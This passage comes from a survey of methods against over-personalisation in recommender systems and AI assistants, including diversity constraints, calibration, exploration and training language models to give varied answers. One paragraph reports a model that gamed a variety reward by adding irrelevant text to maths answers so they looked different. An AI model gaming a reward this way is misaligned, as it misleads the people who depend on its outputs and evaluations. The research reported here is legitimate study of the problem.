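|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 7.58% | 0.108 | 9.52 |
| Standard with re-ranking | 7.56% | 0.103 | 9.87 |
| Standard with UCI | 7.67% | 0.078 | 9.88 |
| Neural | 7.74% | 0.114 | 10.27 |
| Neural with re-ranking | 7.41% | 0.103 | 10.33 |
| Neural with UCI | 7.67% | 0.076 | 9.90 |

UCI is better at making age groups more alike than at giving each person a wider choice. It reduced the separation between age groups by 28% and 34%, but had only a small effect on the variety each person saw, and that variety fell with the neural recommender.

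When users could name a category they wanted, recall on a set of film ratings rose from 6.6% to about 21%. But the researchers took the category from the same later choices they used for scoring, so the test simulates a user who knows exactly what they will want. With books, naming a category reduced the average list from three categories to one, which confines the user to a new bubble. The counterfactual step added almost nothing to accuracy here. For the standard recommender, recall was 20.94% without it and 20.95% with it.

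The formula also suggests a simple correction for assistants, which is to leave the user's tastes out of the context for a random share of requests. In the earlier dinner example, an even mixture of the answers with and without the note about Italian food gives 50% lasagne, 25% tagine, 15% tacos and 5% each for risotto and roast chicken. The mixture's entropy is 1.84 bits, compared with 0.92 with the note and 1.85 without it, so in this invented case personalising half the answers loses almost no variety. Allergies and other constraints would have to stay in the context every time.

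Sun and colleagues' subtraction of the shift caused by a user's history was a similar correction inside a language model.

### Boredom in CIRS

Most recommenders assume that a user who loves lasagne will be just as pleased with the tenth one. Gao, Wang and colleagues (2022), in *CIRS*, ask instead whether a user would still be satisfied with an item after seeing too much like it. Their recommender divides a user's estimated interest $y$ by a term that grows with overexposure $e$:

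$$\text{satisfaction} = \frac{y}{1+e}, \qquad e = \alpha\beta \sum_{l} \exp\left(-\frac{t-t_l}{\tau}\, d_l\right)$$

The sum covers the items $l$ the user has already received. For each one, $t-t_l$ is the time since the user received it and $d_l$ is how much it differs from the new item. The parameter $\alpha$ is the user's sensitivity to repetition, $\beta$ is how quickly the item becomes tiresome, and $\tau$ is a constant that sets the time scale. For example, lasagne with an interest of 0.9 and an overexposure of 2 has a predicted satisfaction of 0.3. A tagine with an interest of 0.6 and an overexposure of 0.2 scores 0.5, so the system would recommend the tagine.

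Oddly, when two items are of exactly the same kind, $d_l$ is zero and the exponential equals 1 however much time has passed, so a lasagne from last year counts as much as one from yesterday.

Gao and colleagues analysed 34 million views by 7,176 users of Kuaishou, a Chinese video app, to show that overexposure lowers satisfaction. The more videos with the same tag a user had watched within an hour, the less of each video they watched and the less time they spent in the comments. Gao and colleagues treat this as proof, but someone who skips quickly through videos will see more of them in an hour and watch less of each, whether or not they are bored.

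The researchers trained CIRS to recommend items using a model of users built from past records. They then tested it with simulated shoppers and with the recorded reactions of Kuaishou users who had watched nearly every video in a set. In these tests, a session ended when a recommendation was too similar to recent ones. CIRS achieved the highest total satisfaction in both tests, but this rule favours recommenders that avoid repetition, as CIRS is designed to do. When the researchers made the rule stricter, CIRS lost its advantage, and under the strictest versions simpler recommenders did better.

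An assistant could use a boredom term to avoid repetition, but the term would not widen a first answer. When the host first asks for a dinner idea, the assistant has not yet suggested lasagne, so the term is zero and the host's love of Italian food has its full effect.

### Breaking the link between Italian food and tomato

*Avoiding Over-Personalization with Rule-Guided Knowledge Graph Adaptation for LLM Recommendations* (Spadea and Seneviratne, 2025) describes the closest case to an assistant, a recipe recommender in which a language model reads a user's preferences and writes the recommendation. The system stores the preferences as a knowledge graph, a set of linked facts such as "this user gave lasagne five stars" and "lasagne contains tomato". When the user asks for a recipe with a certain trait, such as being Italian, the model receives the graph with the request.

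The system first looks for pairs of features that dominate the user's record. For a requested feature $F$ and a second feature $G$, the bias score is

$$q(F,G) = \frac{1}{\mu\,|O_F|}\sum_{o \in O_{F,G}} \left(R(o)-\mu\right)$$

$O_F$ is the set of rated recipes with the requested feature, $O_{F,G}$ is the set with both features, $R(o)$ is the user's rating from 0 to 5, and $\mu$ is the neutral rating of 2.5. Suppose a user has rated five Italian dishes, four of which contain tomato. Those four have ratings of 5, 5, 5 and 4, so the score is $9/12.5 = 0.72$. This is above the suggested threshold of 0.5, so the system treats tomato as a bubble within Italian food.

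The score has two weaknesses. It ignores the rating of the fifth dish, so a user who likes pesto just as much gets the same 0.72. It also has no minimum number of ratings. A user who has rated only one Italian dish, a tomato pasta with four stars, scores 0.6, and the system again treats one good meal as a strong habit.

Once it finds such a pair, the system can change the graph in three ways before the model receives it:

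- Soft adaptation turns high ratings into low ones but keeps their order, so a margherita pizza with five stars gets two and a tomato pasta with four gets one.
- Hard adaptation gives both dishes zero stars.
- Removal deletes both dishes from the graph.

The system learns by trial and error what share of the matching dishes to change, either for each user or for all users together. It raises the share if the recommendations still contain tomato and lowers it if they are no longer Italian.

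The researchers took 20 users from the recipe site Food.com and made ten requests for each. An answer could meet the request and avoid the dominant link (cannoli), meet it but repeat the link (margherita pizza), or fail to meet it (ratatouille).

| Change to the graph | Avoids the link | Repeats the link | Fails the request |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.2% | 25.8% | 49.0% |
| None, with an instruction to avoid the link | 19.3% | 18.6% | 62.1% |
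| Soft, share set per user | 32.4% | 21.6% | 46.0% |
| Soft, one share for all | 25.2% | 25.8% | 49.0% |
| Hard, share set per user | 28.5% | 21.5% | 50.0% |
| Hard, one share for all | 27.7% | 19.8% | 52.5% |
| Removal, share set per user | 30.2% | 24.2% | 45.6% |
| Removal, one share for all | 32.8% | 22.0% | 45.2% |

Removal with one share for everyone produced slightly more new recipes and slightly fewer failures than soft adaptation with a personal share, which Spadea and Seneviratne name as the best method. Their results support neither that choice nor their conclusion that personal settings consistently beat a single one. Removal with one share is also simpler, and it avoids telling the model something false, such as that the user disliked a favourite pizza.

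The gains may also be due to chance. The reported percentages correspond to between 139 and 177 answers per method, not 200, so the scoring seems to have left some answers out. With samples this small, a rise from 25.2% to 32.8% is not statistically significant.

The model was Qwen3-0.6B, which is tiny compared with the models behind commercial assistants, and it failed about half the requests even with an unchanged graph. Its poor response to a plain instruction is therefore weak evidence of how a large model would respond. The test also doesn't measure how varied the answers are, since a model that recommended cannoli every time would get a perfect score on Italian requests.

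For Saturday's dinner, the requested feature would be "dinner" and the dominant feature would be "Italian". If the system had a long record of rated meals, it could remove some of the Italian ones. If the assistant has only one note about food, removing that note is the same as withholding it.

### Imagined histories and real reactions

An invented history can contradict itself. If a program replaces "vegetarian" with "loves steak" but keeps the user's notes about tofu and lentils, the result doesn't describe a realistic user, and the system's response to it may be a poor guide to how it treats real steak lovers. Smaller changes produce more plausible histories but cover a narrower range of users.

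Corrections such as UCI and CIRS depend on a causal diagram that the researchers draw themselves. Gao and colleagues warn in their survey that such diagrams may be wrong or leave out the real cause, and that they usually contain only a few variables. Whether someone visits a restaurant, for example, depends on its location, food, brand and price. A recommender can predict well with a wrong diagram, so accurate predictions don't show that the estimated causes are right.

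Researchers ran all the recommender tests above on past records or simulated users. The UCI team explains that trials on a live service are expensive and unavailable to most researchers. Past records are especially ill-suited to testing variety, because users could mostly choose only what an earlier system had shown them. If the host never saw a tagine, a recommender gets no credit for suggesting one, even if the host would have loved it. The tests may therefore overstate the loss of accuracy. They may also overstate the gain in diversity, because they count a dish the host would hate as much as one the host would enjoy.

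For assistants, training on many invented profiles carries a further risk, because it teaches the model that details about the user can change without affecting the answer much. That is useful when the detail is a love of Italian food but dangerous when it is an allergy. The invented profiles would therefore have to vary users' tastes while every answer still respected their constraints.

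## Entropy and other diversity constraints

Anand and colleagues' copied training examples made Twitch recommendations more varied but gave no control over how varied they would be. A diversity constraint directly sets a minimum variety that a set of answers or recommendations must reach, whatever the system predicts the user will like. Most of the evidence on such constraints comes from recommender systems.

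### The best mix for a given amount of variety

Suppose an assistant can suggest several dishes for Saturday, and $r_i$ is a score for how well dish $i$ suits the host. The assistant has to choose the probability $p_i$ of suggesting each dish. It should make the expected relevance as high as possible while keeping entropy at or above a minimum $h$:

$$\max_p \sum_i p_i r_i \quad \text{such that} \quad -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i \ge h, \quad \sum_i p_i = 1$$

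Without the minimum, the assistant would suggest the highest-scoring dish every time. To solve the problem with the minimum, put a price $\tau$ on entropy and a price $\mu$ on the rule that the probabilities add up to 1, then find the highest point of

$$\sum_i p_i r_i + \tau\Big(-\sum_i p_i \ln p_i - h\Big) + \mu\Big(1-\sum_i p_i\Big)$$

At the highest point, the slope with respect to each $p_i$ is zero, so $r_i - \tau(\ln p_i + 1) - \mu = 0$. This means that $\ln p_i$ equals $r_i/\tau$ plus a constant that is the same for every dish. Therefore $p_i \propto e^{r_i/\tau}$, or in full

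$$p_i = \frac{e^{r_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{r_j/\tau}}$$

No other set of probabilities with at least this much entropy has a higher expected relevance. The table shows the result for four dishes with relevances of 1.0, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4.

| $\tau$ | Lasagne (1.0) | Risotto (0.8) | Tagine (0.6) | Tacos (0.4) | Entropy | Expected relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near zero | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0 bits | 1.00 |
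| 0.1 | 86% | 12% | 2% | 0.2% | 0.66 bits | 0.97 |
| 0.2 | 64% | 24% | 9% | 3% | 1.37 bits | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 41% | 28% | 19% | 12% | 1.86 bits | 0.80 |
| Very large | 25% | 25% | 25% | 25% | 2.00 bits | 0.70 |

With $\tau = 0.2$, the assistant reaches 1.37 bits at an expected relevance of 0.90, so variety lowers relevance by 0.10. Relevance falls faster as the mix gets more even. The first 0.66 bits lower it by only 0.03, while the last 0.14 bits lower it by 0.10.

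Fixing $\tau$ instead of $h$ does not guarantee a minimum entropy. If the host cooks lasagne so often that its score rises to 1.5, a $\tau$ of 0.2 gives lasagne 96% of the suggestions and leaves 0.31 bits of entropy. To keep entropy at 1.37 bits, the assistant would have to raise $\tau$ as its predictions became more one-sided. Tang and colleagues' simulated recommender used the same formula with a fixed setting, and its variety fell over time.

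The formula also gives every dish some chance of being selected. Before applying it, an assistant would therefore have to remove any dish that could trigger an allergy.

Entropy depends on what counts as an option. With $\tau = 0.2$, it is 1.37 bits over dishes but 0.63 bits over cuisines, because 88% of the suggestions are Italian. Recommender research uses both approaches. *Diversity in Network-Friendly Recommendations* (2024) calculates entropy over individual items, while *Multimodal Decoupling for Diversified Recommendation through Semantic and Structural Shaping* (2026) calculates it over categories and rewards the recommender for higher entropy during training.

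### Lists without near-duplicates

Other methods use a measure of how similar two items are, so they can treat lasagne and risotto as closer to each other than either is to a tagine. Maximal marginal relevance (MMR), which dates from 1998 and comes from document search, builds a list one item at a time. If $S$ is the list so far and $s_{ij}$ the similarity of items $i$ and $j$, the next item is

$$\arg\max_{i \notin S}\; \Big[\, w\, r_i - (1-w) \max_{j \in S} s_{ij} \Big]$$

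The weight $w$ sets the balance between relevance and novelty. Suppose $w$ is 0.5 and lasagne, which is already on the list, has a similarity of 0.8 to risotto and 0.1 to both the tagine and tacos. Risotto then scores $0.40 - 0.40 = 0$, the tagine $0.30 - 0.05 = 0.25$ and tacos $0.20 - 0.05 = 0.15$, so the tagine comes next. With $w$ close to 1, MMR would pick the risotto instead, so it doesn't guarantee a minimum level of variety.

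A determinantal point process (DPP) scores a whole set at once. Physicists first used DPPs to describe fermions, particles that cannot share the same state. *Learning Determinantal Point Processes* (2012) explains how to split the score into the quality of the items and their diversity. For two items with qualities $q_i$ and $q_j$,

$$P(\{i,j\}) \propto q_i^2\, q_j^2\, (1 - s_{ij}^2)$$

With relevance as quality, lasagne and risotto score $1 \times 0.64 \times 0.36 = 0.23$, and lasagne and the tagine score $1 \times 0.36 \times 0.99 = 0.36$. Two identical items score zero, so a DPP never selects them together. For larger sets, the last factor becomes the determinant of a table of all the similarities. The determinant also measures how different the items are. A DPP makes varied sets more likely but does not require them.

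### Calibration to the user's own mix

In *Calibrated Recommendations*, Steck (2018) proposed that a recommended list should match the proportions of a user's past choices. In Steck's example, a user has watched 70 romances and 30 action films, so a calibrated list of ten would contain seven romances and three action films.

A recommender optimised only for accuracy can easily pick ten romances. In a large set of film ratings, the most popular film in a genre was about 2.1 times as likely to be chosen as the tenth. If a user chooses romance 2.33 times as often as action, even the tenth romance is slightly more likely to be chosen than the most popular action film.

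To calibrate a list, Steck compares the genre shares in the user's history, $p(g)$, with those in the list, $q(g)$:

$$C = \sum_g p(g) \ln \frac{p(g)}{q(g)}$$

This is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when the two mixes are the same. (Steck blends 1% of $p$ into $q$ to avoid dividing by zero.) The method then builds the list film by film to maximise $(1-\lambda)$ times the total predicted relevance minus $\lambda C$. Steck tested it on the past choices of about 140,000 MovieLens users. Recall is again the share of held-out choices that appear among the ten recommendations.

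| Weight on calibration ($\lambda$) | Recall | Distance from the user's mix ($C$) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20.9% | 0.677 |
| 0.2 | 20.9% | 0.465 |
| 0.5 | 19.9% | 0.274 |
| 0.8 | 17.0% | 0.128 |
| 0.99 | 9.0% | 0.054 |

As with entropy, the first improvements have little effect on accuracy. A weight of 0.2 reduced the distance by almost a third without lowering recall, while a weight of 0.99 cut recall by more than half. Most later work uses this re-ranking approach, according to a survey of the field, *Calibrated Recommendations* (2025).

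Calibration protects minor interests because $C$ grows quickly when a list leaves out a genre the user has watched. For the user in the example, a list of ten romances has a distance of 1.13, and a list of seven romances and three action films has a distance of zero. But a genre the user has never watched has $p(g) = 0$ and adds nothing to the sum, so including it does not reduce $C$. Replacing one of the seven romances with a documentary raises the distance from zero to 0.11, because romance is then underrepresented, so the best calibrated list contains no documentary.

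Steck acknowledges that calibration can keep users in a filter bubble and suggests mixing other genres into the target:

$$\bar p(g) = \beta\, p_0(g) + (1-\beta)\, p(g)$$

Here $p_0$ gives every genre some weight. With ten equally weighted genres and $\beta = 0.2$, the target becomes 58% romance, 26% action and 2% for each of the other eight. Those eight together would get one or two places in a list of ten. Steck recommends this extension for practical use but left it out of the experiments.

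Calibration would work badly for an assistant that knows little about a user. If the only note about food is "The user loves Italian food", the user's recorded mix is 100% Italian, and a perfectly calibrated assistant would suggest only Italian food.

### A minimum share for each category

A bandit algorithm recommends one item at a time, observes whether the user likes it, and gradually favours the items that do best. If nothing stops it, nearly all its recommendations may end up coming from one category. Celis, Kapoor and colleagues (2019), in *Controlling Polarization in Personalization*, prevent this by letting the user set limits for each category. If $G$ is a category and $p_a$ is the probability of recommending item $a$, then

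$$\ell_G \le \sum_{a \in G} p_a \le u_G$$

An earlier version of the work, *An Algorithmic Framework to Control Bias in Bandit-based Personalization* (2018), gives the example of a news feed in which neither Republican-leaning nor Democratic-leaning articles may make up more than 75% of the feed. With only these two categories, every reader gets at least 25% from each side. The algorithm can still personalise which articles it shows within each category.

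When each item belongs to one category, the faster of the two algorithms in the 2018 version works as follows:

1. It estimates how much the user likes each item from the reactions so far.
2. It gives each category its minimum share and puts that share on the category's best item. The rest goes to the best items overall, up to each category's maximum.
3. Occasionally, and less often over time, it draws from a fixed mix that also respects the limits, so that it keeps learning about other items.

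The limits hold at every step, and the algorithm performs almost as well as the best policy that obeys the same limits. But they constrain only the probability of showing each category, so a category with a 25% share still has a 6% chance of being absent from ten articles in a row.

The more the user dislikes the extra items, the more a diversity constraint lowers satisfaction. In one simulation, the best item in the preferred category pleased the user 82% of the time and the best item in the other category 72% of the time. Reserving at least 25% of recommendations for the other category therefore reduced the satisfaction rate by about $0.25 \times 0.10$, or 2.5 percentage points.

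Celis and colleagues also ran simulations based on the reading records of 21 people. They assumed that readers got nothing from categories they had never read, which is pessimistic, since a reader may never have seen a good article from the category. Under the strictest limits, the algorithm did hardly better than random selection within those limits.

### What variety costs on real users

Most of these tests measure the downside of added diversity as a loss of accuracy in predicting past choices. *Don't Waste It* (2025) reports that a recommender's lists became less varied as training progressed, and that higher entropy usually went with less accurate rankings. Giving the recommender structured human knowledge about the items partly overcame this trade-off, making its lists both more accurate and more varied.

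The trade-off also depends on how researchers count success. Suppose the host has a 70% chance of wanting Italian food on Saturday and a 30% chance of wanting Moroccan, and any dish from the right cuisine has a 50% chance of appealing. Three Italian suggestions contain 1.05 appealing dishes on average, while two Italian and one Moroccan contain only 0.85. But the host will cook only one dish, and the chance that at least one appeals is 61% with three Italian dishes and 68% with the mixture. *Reconciling the accuracy-diversity trade-off in recommendations* (2023) argues more generally that when people can use only a few items on a list, the best list is varied even if they don't value variety for its own sake.

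Only live systems can measure how users react to items they would not otherwise have seen. In *Beyond Centralization*, Slokom and Bellogin (2026) ran a federated film recommender for 53 days with 22 participants. Each person's viewing history stayed on their own device, and only updates to the model left it. Participants could switch between personalised rankings and a version that used MMR to make 60% of the list varied in genre and 40% personal. They clicked on 65.37% of the personalised recommendations and 62.07% of those in the varied version.

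That difference could easily be due to chance. Participants received 1,867 recommendations. If half came from each mode and every click was independent, the margin of error would be about 4.4 points, and repeated clicks by the same few people could widen it. Slokom and Bellogin report no significance test. Participants also chose the mode themselves, so they may have switched to the varied version when they were already bored. Even if the difference is real, the varied version lost only 5% of its clicks while devoting most of the list to variety.

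Slokom and Bellogin conclude that variety works best as an option users can choose. Participants changed their settings 248 times, but the comparison of click rates is too weak to support a rule for other systems.

The Spotify experiment was far larger and found a much greater loss from a more drastic change. Its results imply that replacing personalised podcast suggestions with popular ones would reduce plays by about 22%. But this would give up most personalisation, whereas a diversity constraint would keep it and add a minimum of variety.

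### Constraints within an answer and across answers

An assistant could apply a diversity constraint to the options in a single answer or to the answers it would give if the user asked repeatedly. Only the first ensures that a user who asks once sees a range of options.

The assistant could write ten candidate dishes, use MMR to choose three, and present them in one answer. The host would still see lasagne, along with a tagine and tacos. Wang and colleagues' useful-item recall could test whether this brings back options that suit the user. But the answer would be longer, which some users don't want.

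To vary its suggestions across repeated answers, the assistant would draw one dish each time, using the probabilities in the first table. With $\tau = 0.2$, the host would get something other than lasagne 36% of the time, but would see only one dish per answer. Unless they asked again, they would get a less relevant suggestion on average without seeing the variety.

A program outside the model would have to enforce this kind of constraint, because the model writes each answer separately. The program could collect ten answers, group them by meaning and draw from the groups with the right probabilities, but it could only choose among dishes the model had suggested. If all ten answers recommended the same dish, as often happened when the model used memory in Tan and colleagues' experiment, the program would need some answers written without the user's tastes in the context.

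### Different words and different meanings

The program would also have to group answers by meaning, because variety in wording can hide a lack of different options. If $Y$ is the exact text of an answer and $C$ is the option it recommends, then

$$H(Y) = H(C) + H(Y \mid C)$$

The last term measures how much the wording varies among answers that recommend the same option. An assistant that always recommends lasagne, in eight equally likely wordings, would satisfy a constraint on $H(Y)$ because it has 3 bits of entropy over texts, even though it has none over options.

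Raising the sampling temperature has a similar weakness. Temperature $T$ enters the model's choice of each word in the same way that $\tau$ enters the choice of dish:

$$P(\text{word}) \propto e^{z/T}$$

Here $z$ is the model's score for the word. If a single word decided the dish, and the model gave lasagne 80%, risotto 10% and a tagine 10%, doubling the temperature from 1 to 2 would lower lasagne to 59%. But the higher temperature also affects every other word. If it raised the chance of each word being bad from 0.1% to 1%, the chance of writing a 200-word recipe without a bad word would fall from 82% to 13%.

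Raising the temperature also can't bring back an option that the model gives almost no probability. In Tan and colleagues' test, raising it above 1.0 added little variety to answers generated with memory.

### Training language models for varied answers

Tian and colleagues trained SteeM with reinforcement learning, which tends to make a model's answers more alike if it rewards only quality. Several methods from 2025 and 2026 also reward variety.

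Li, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Jointly Reinforcing Diversity and Quality in Language Model Generations*, describe a method called Darling, developed at Meta. The model writes eight answers to each request, and a classifier decides which pairs mean the same thing. An answer's diversity is the share of the other seven that differ from it, and

$$\text{reward} = \text{quality} \times \text{diversity}$$

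Suppose six of the eight answers recommend lasagne, one a tagine and one tacos. A lasagne answer with a quality of 0.9 differs from two of the other seven, so its reward is $0.9 \times 2/7 = 0.26$. A tagine answer with a quality of 0.7 differs from all seven, so its reward is $0.7 \times 7/7 = 0.7$.

The researchers trained two Llama models on 10,000 real requests. The table compares Darling with ordinary reinforcement learning for quality. The win rate, adjusted for length, is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the model's answer to a reference answer.

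| Model and training | Different answers out of ten | Distinct four-word sequences | Win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B, original | 5.28 | 93.9% | 31.9% |
| Trained for quality | 2.08 | 92.8% | 48.7% |
| Trained with Darling | 5.49 | 96.0% | 55.2% |
| Llama 3.3 70B, original | 2.95 | 91.7% | 44.6% |
| Trained for quality | 2.31 | 94.6% | 73.3% |
| Trained with Darling | 4.26 | 95.3% | 80.4% |

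A developer who measured only the variety of wording would have missed that training for quality reduced the number of different answers. In the smaller model, training more than halved that number but hardly changed the variety of wording. In the larger model, the number of different answers fell while the wording became more varied.

With Darling, both models gave more varied answers than they had originally, and the judge rated them better. However, Darling's classifier learned from the same human labels as the original classifier in *NoveltyBench*, the test used to count different answers, so some of the gain in variety may come from the models learning what such classifiers classify as different.

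In one printed example, a user asks for a single shop for a leather wallet and doesn't want to hear the reasoning. The original 70B model answers "Amazon" all four times. After training with Darling, it suggests Fossil, Bellroy (twice) and Coach, but each time it adds a paragraph of reasons the user didn't want.

Chen, Chakraborty and colleagues (2025), in *Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses*, use the determinant from DPPs instead. Their method, DQO, rewards a group of $k$ answers to request $x$ for

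$$\sum_{i=1}^{k} r(x,y_i) + \alpha \log \det L(y_1,\dots,y_k)$$

The first term adds up the quality of the answers, and the table of similarities $L$ compares their embeddings. (In practice, DQO adds a constant to the diagonal of $L$ so that very similar answers don't send the logarithm towards minus infinity.)

Chen and colleagues trained a model to recommend a city to visit and asked it 100 times. When trained for quality alone, it kept recommending the same city. When also rewarded for the average distance between pairs of answers, it mostly recommended two cities, because two groups of answers that are far apart already have a high average distance. Rewarding the determinant produced the widest range of cities.

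On a general test of following instructions, DQO raised the average quality score from 5.65 to 5.92 and made answers more varied. Doubling the weight on diversity increased variety further but lowered quality to 5.42. A rival method that rewarded entropy over words scored 4.71 for quality, although it did no harm on school mathematics problems.

More recent work also compares whole answers by meaning. *SetPO* (2026) rewards answers that differ from the others a model tends to give to the same problem. *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse* (2026) took groups of models that talk to each other and trained them to move away from what they had already said, which raised the measured variety of their conversations in three runs of 200 rounds.

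The tests of Darling and DQO did not include user memory, so they don't show whether the extra variety would remain with personalisation. Tan and colleagues found that most models' answers had similarly little variety under mem0, however varied they were without memory, so a model trained with Darling might also lose its extra variety.

Developers could include user memories in the training requests, so that the model has to vary its answers even when a memory mentions Italian food. The quality score would have to reflect what suits the particular user, or the model could earn a high reward for answers that ignore an allergy. *Beyond Retrieval* (2026), a paper on personalising language models, lists diversity objectives of this kind as future work.

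### Different but worthless options

Bad options can satisfy a minimum-entropy constraint just as well as good ones. If an assistant replaced the risotto, tagine and tacos with three inedible dishes at the same probabilities, entropy would still be 1.37 bits. The optimum avoids this only if the inedible dishes have lower relevance scores.

Models can learn to exploit a weak score. When Chen and colleagues rewarded mathematics answers only for a correct result and for variety, the model learned to solve the problem and then add irrelevant text, which made its answers look different. They switched to a model that scored the quality of the whole answer. Darling multiplies quality by diversity, so an answer with a quality of 0.1 can never get a reward above 0.1, however unusual it is. This gives some protection, but it also relies on a good judge of quality.

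The objection is strongest when a question has one correct answer. Suppose a user asks for the safe dose of a medicine, and the assistant must keep entropy at 0.5 bits or more. If it can choose between one correct and one false answer, it would have to give the false one at least 11% of the time. The minimum should therefore depend on the request, with zero for a factual question and a higher value for a dinner idea. The assistant would have to tell these kinds of request apart, and mistakes could lead to false answers to factual questions or too little variety in open-ended ones.

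However, relevance scores are themselves biased. A system that learned them from the user's history may score a tagine too low because the host has never tried one, so variety in the first example could reduce true relevance by less than 0.10.

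## Showing people things outside their profile

A list can satisfy a diversity constraint without containing anything new to the user. Steck's calibrated film list mixes romance and action in the right proportions but leaves out the documentary, and a varied set of dinner ideas may contain only dishes the host already cooks. Out-of-profile exposure means deliberately showing a user things their history does not predict they will choose. Its supporters hope some of them will be serendipitous.

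### Novel, random and serendipitous

A serendipitous suggestion must be welcome as well as novel. Any tagine is novel to a host who has only cooked Italian food, but it is serendipitous only if the host is glad of the suggestion.

Serendipity is hard to measure. Binst, Michiels and Smets (2025), in *What Is Serendipity?*, point out a contradiction in many studies of recommenders, which count an item as unexpected if it differs from the user's profile and as relevant if it resembles the profile. A serendipitous item would have to both differ from the profile and resemble it. Other studies equate unexpectedness with low popularity, with distance from a very simple recommender's suggestions, or with the surprise that users report. The same recommender can do well on one of these measures and badly on another.

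Binst and colleagues interviewed 17 people in Belgium about discoveries they had made on services such as Spotify, Instagram and Netflix. They concluded that a serendipitous find has to feel fortuitous, refreshing and enriching, and that these three qualities together are enough. Each quality can arise in several ways. For example, an item may enrich someone by being useful, making them curious or moving them. It can do any of these without resembling their past choices, which removes the contradiction.

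An item can also be refreshing without being new. Some interviewees described reconnecting with something they used to like. *RecField* (2026) mentions a system that displays people's own music collections to help them rediscover songs they haven't played for a while. An assistant could likewise use its memory to surprise people, for example by suggesting a soup the host loved three years ago, provided no forgetting rule has deleted that record.

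Ten of the 17 interviewees were aged 20 to 30, and some knew the interviewer. The interviews are good evidence that serendipity takes several forms, but they can't show how common each form is.

### Four arguments for it

The most direct argument is that people can't ask for what they don't know exists. One user told Xie and Qi in an interview, "I can't search for a hobby I haven't heard of." People also seem to like such discoveries. For *How Serendipity Improves User Satisfaction with Recommendations?*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2019) surveyed more than 3,000 users of the Chinese shopping app Taobao. Shoppers who found a recommendation more serendipitous were more satisfied with it and more willing to buy, and the link with satisfaction was stronger among curious people. Survey answers alone can't establish the direction of the effect, because being pleased with a product may also lead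 a shopper to remember it as a lucky find.

A second argument is that tastes change, and an assistant that never suggests a tagine may never learn that the host now likes Moroccan food.

The American legal scholar Cass Sunstein makes a more political case in *Republic.com* (2001), arguing that a democracy needs people to come across material they did not choose in advance and to have experiences in common. Newspapers and broadcasters used to provide both. An assistant that gave every user a different random suggestion would meet only the first need, because it would broaden each person's range without giving users a shared experience.

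A system needs to try things to get information it lacks about a user. Engineers call this exploration, as opposed to exploitation, which means using the information it already has.

### Losing a little now to learn something

Suppose lasagne pleases the host 70% of the time. The assistant has no record of how the host feels about tagine, which is equally likely to please them 90% or 30% of the time. That averages 60%, so lasagne is the better suggestion for a single dinner.

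Now suppose one try is enough to reveal which figure is right. From then on, the assistant can suggest whichever dish is better, which pleases the host 90% of the time in one case and 70% in the other, or 80% on average. Over $n$ dinners, the expected number of successes is

$$0.7n \;\text{ with lasagne every time}, \qquad 0.6 + 0.8(n-1) \;\text{ with tagine first}$$

The totals are equal after two dinners, and after ten they are 7.0 and 7.8. Real reactions are noisier, so learning would take more than one dinner, but the loss would still come immediately and the gain later.

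The simplest way to explore is to reserve a fixed share of suggestions, such as one in ten, for items picked at random. A more selective rule, called an upper confidence bound, adds a bonus for uncertainty and picks the item with the highest

$$\hat r_i + c\,\sigma_i$$

Here $\hat r_i$ is the estimated chance that the user will like item $i$, $\sigma_i$ is the uncertainty of that estimate and $c$ sets how strongly the system favours uncertain items. With $c = 1$, lasagne with an uncertainty of 0.02 scores 0.72. The tagine, with an uncertainty of 0.30, scores 0.90, so the system suggests it. If several tagines leave the estimate at 0.60 but cut the uncertainty to 0.05, the score drops to 0.65 and the system goes back to lasagne. Unlike random selection, this rule stops testing a dish once the estimate is fairly certain.

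Short experiments can easily miss the benefit. According to *Long-Term Value of Exploration* (Su, Wang and colleagues, 2023), ordinary tests of exploration often show no change or a drop in user engagement. The researchers, at Google, studied a short-video service with billions of users and looked for the benefit instead by counting how many videos in the catalogue found an audience.

An ordinary experiment can't measure this, because both groups of users watch the same videos. If exploration in one group turns an obscure video into a hit, the other group sees it too. Su and colleagues therefore divided the videos as well as the users, so that, for example, 5% of users explored 5% of the catalogue. The recommender for one group reserved some places for new or little-watched videos. A video no longer qualified for these places once enough viewers had responded well to it, and only its success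 after that point counted.

With exploration, 119.4% more videos got over 100 further positive responses within a week. Over three months, 48.2% more videos got over 10,000, and 53.8% more got over 10 million. The similar three-month gains suggest that exploration found future hits as well as minor successes. In a separate four-week test, the researchers removed part of the catalogue for some users and counted active, satisfied users each day. They conclude that a larger catalogue of discoverable videos improves the long-term experience.

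These are large effects on a live recommender, but they transfer poorly to assistants. Su and colleagues explored items, which they distinguish from exploring users' interests. An assistant has no backlog of new videos to show, and its language model has already learned about tagines, but it lacks knowledge of the host. It may also never find out what happened on Saturday, and without a reaction it has risked a worse suggestion and learned nothing.

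### SERAL: surprises on Taobao

Picking unfamiliar items at random wastes many suggestions. In *Bursting Filter Bubble*, Xi, Weng and colleagues (2025) used language models to guess which unfamiliar products a shopper would like. Their method, SERAL, runs in the "Guess What You Like" section of Taobao's home page. SERAL is a recommender, not an assistant, but it uses written profiles much like an assistant's memory.

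Xi and colleagues needed a definition that a computer could apply to millions of shoppers. They count a product as serendipitous if the shopper clicks on it and has seen nothing from its narrowest category on the last ten days they visited. This captures some real surprises, but it also includes products the shopper was already looking for, such as a new kettle to replace one that broke that morning.

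The method has three stages:

1. A language model condenses each shopper's history, which can run to 10,000 actions, into a profile. One part holds basic facts. Another holds short-term interests, which the model infers from the last two to four weeks of searches and purchases and then checks against earlier tags and actual behaviour. A third holds interests that keep recurring.
2. A small model called SerenGPT learns to read the profile and recent behaviour and write the name of a product that would surprise and please the shopper. Larger models and human annotators remove accidental clicks and other noise from the training examples.
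3. SerenGPT makes its suggestions in advance, because a language model is too slow to run each time someone opens the app. Taobao stores the matching products for up to 24 hours and mixes them with ordinary recommendations. It gives them extra weight, since the final ranking would otherwise favour familiar products.

The second stage includes preference training. SerenGPT suggests several products for the same shopper, and a larger model scores each from 1 to 6. If $y_w$ is the better suggestion and $y_l$ the worse one, training minimises

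$$\left(\log\frac{\pi(y_w)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w)}{\pi(y_l)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l)} - \frac{1}{2\tau}\right)^2$$

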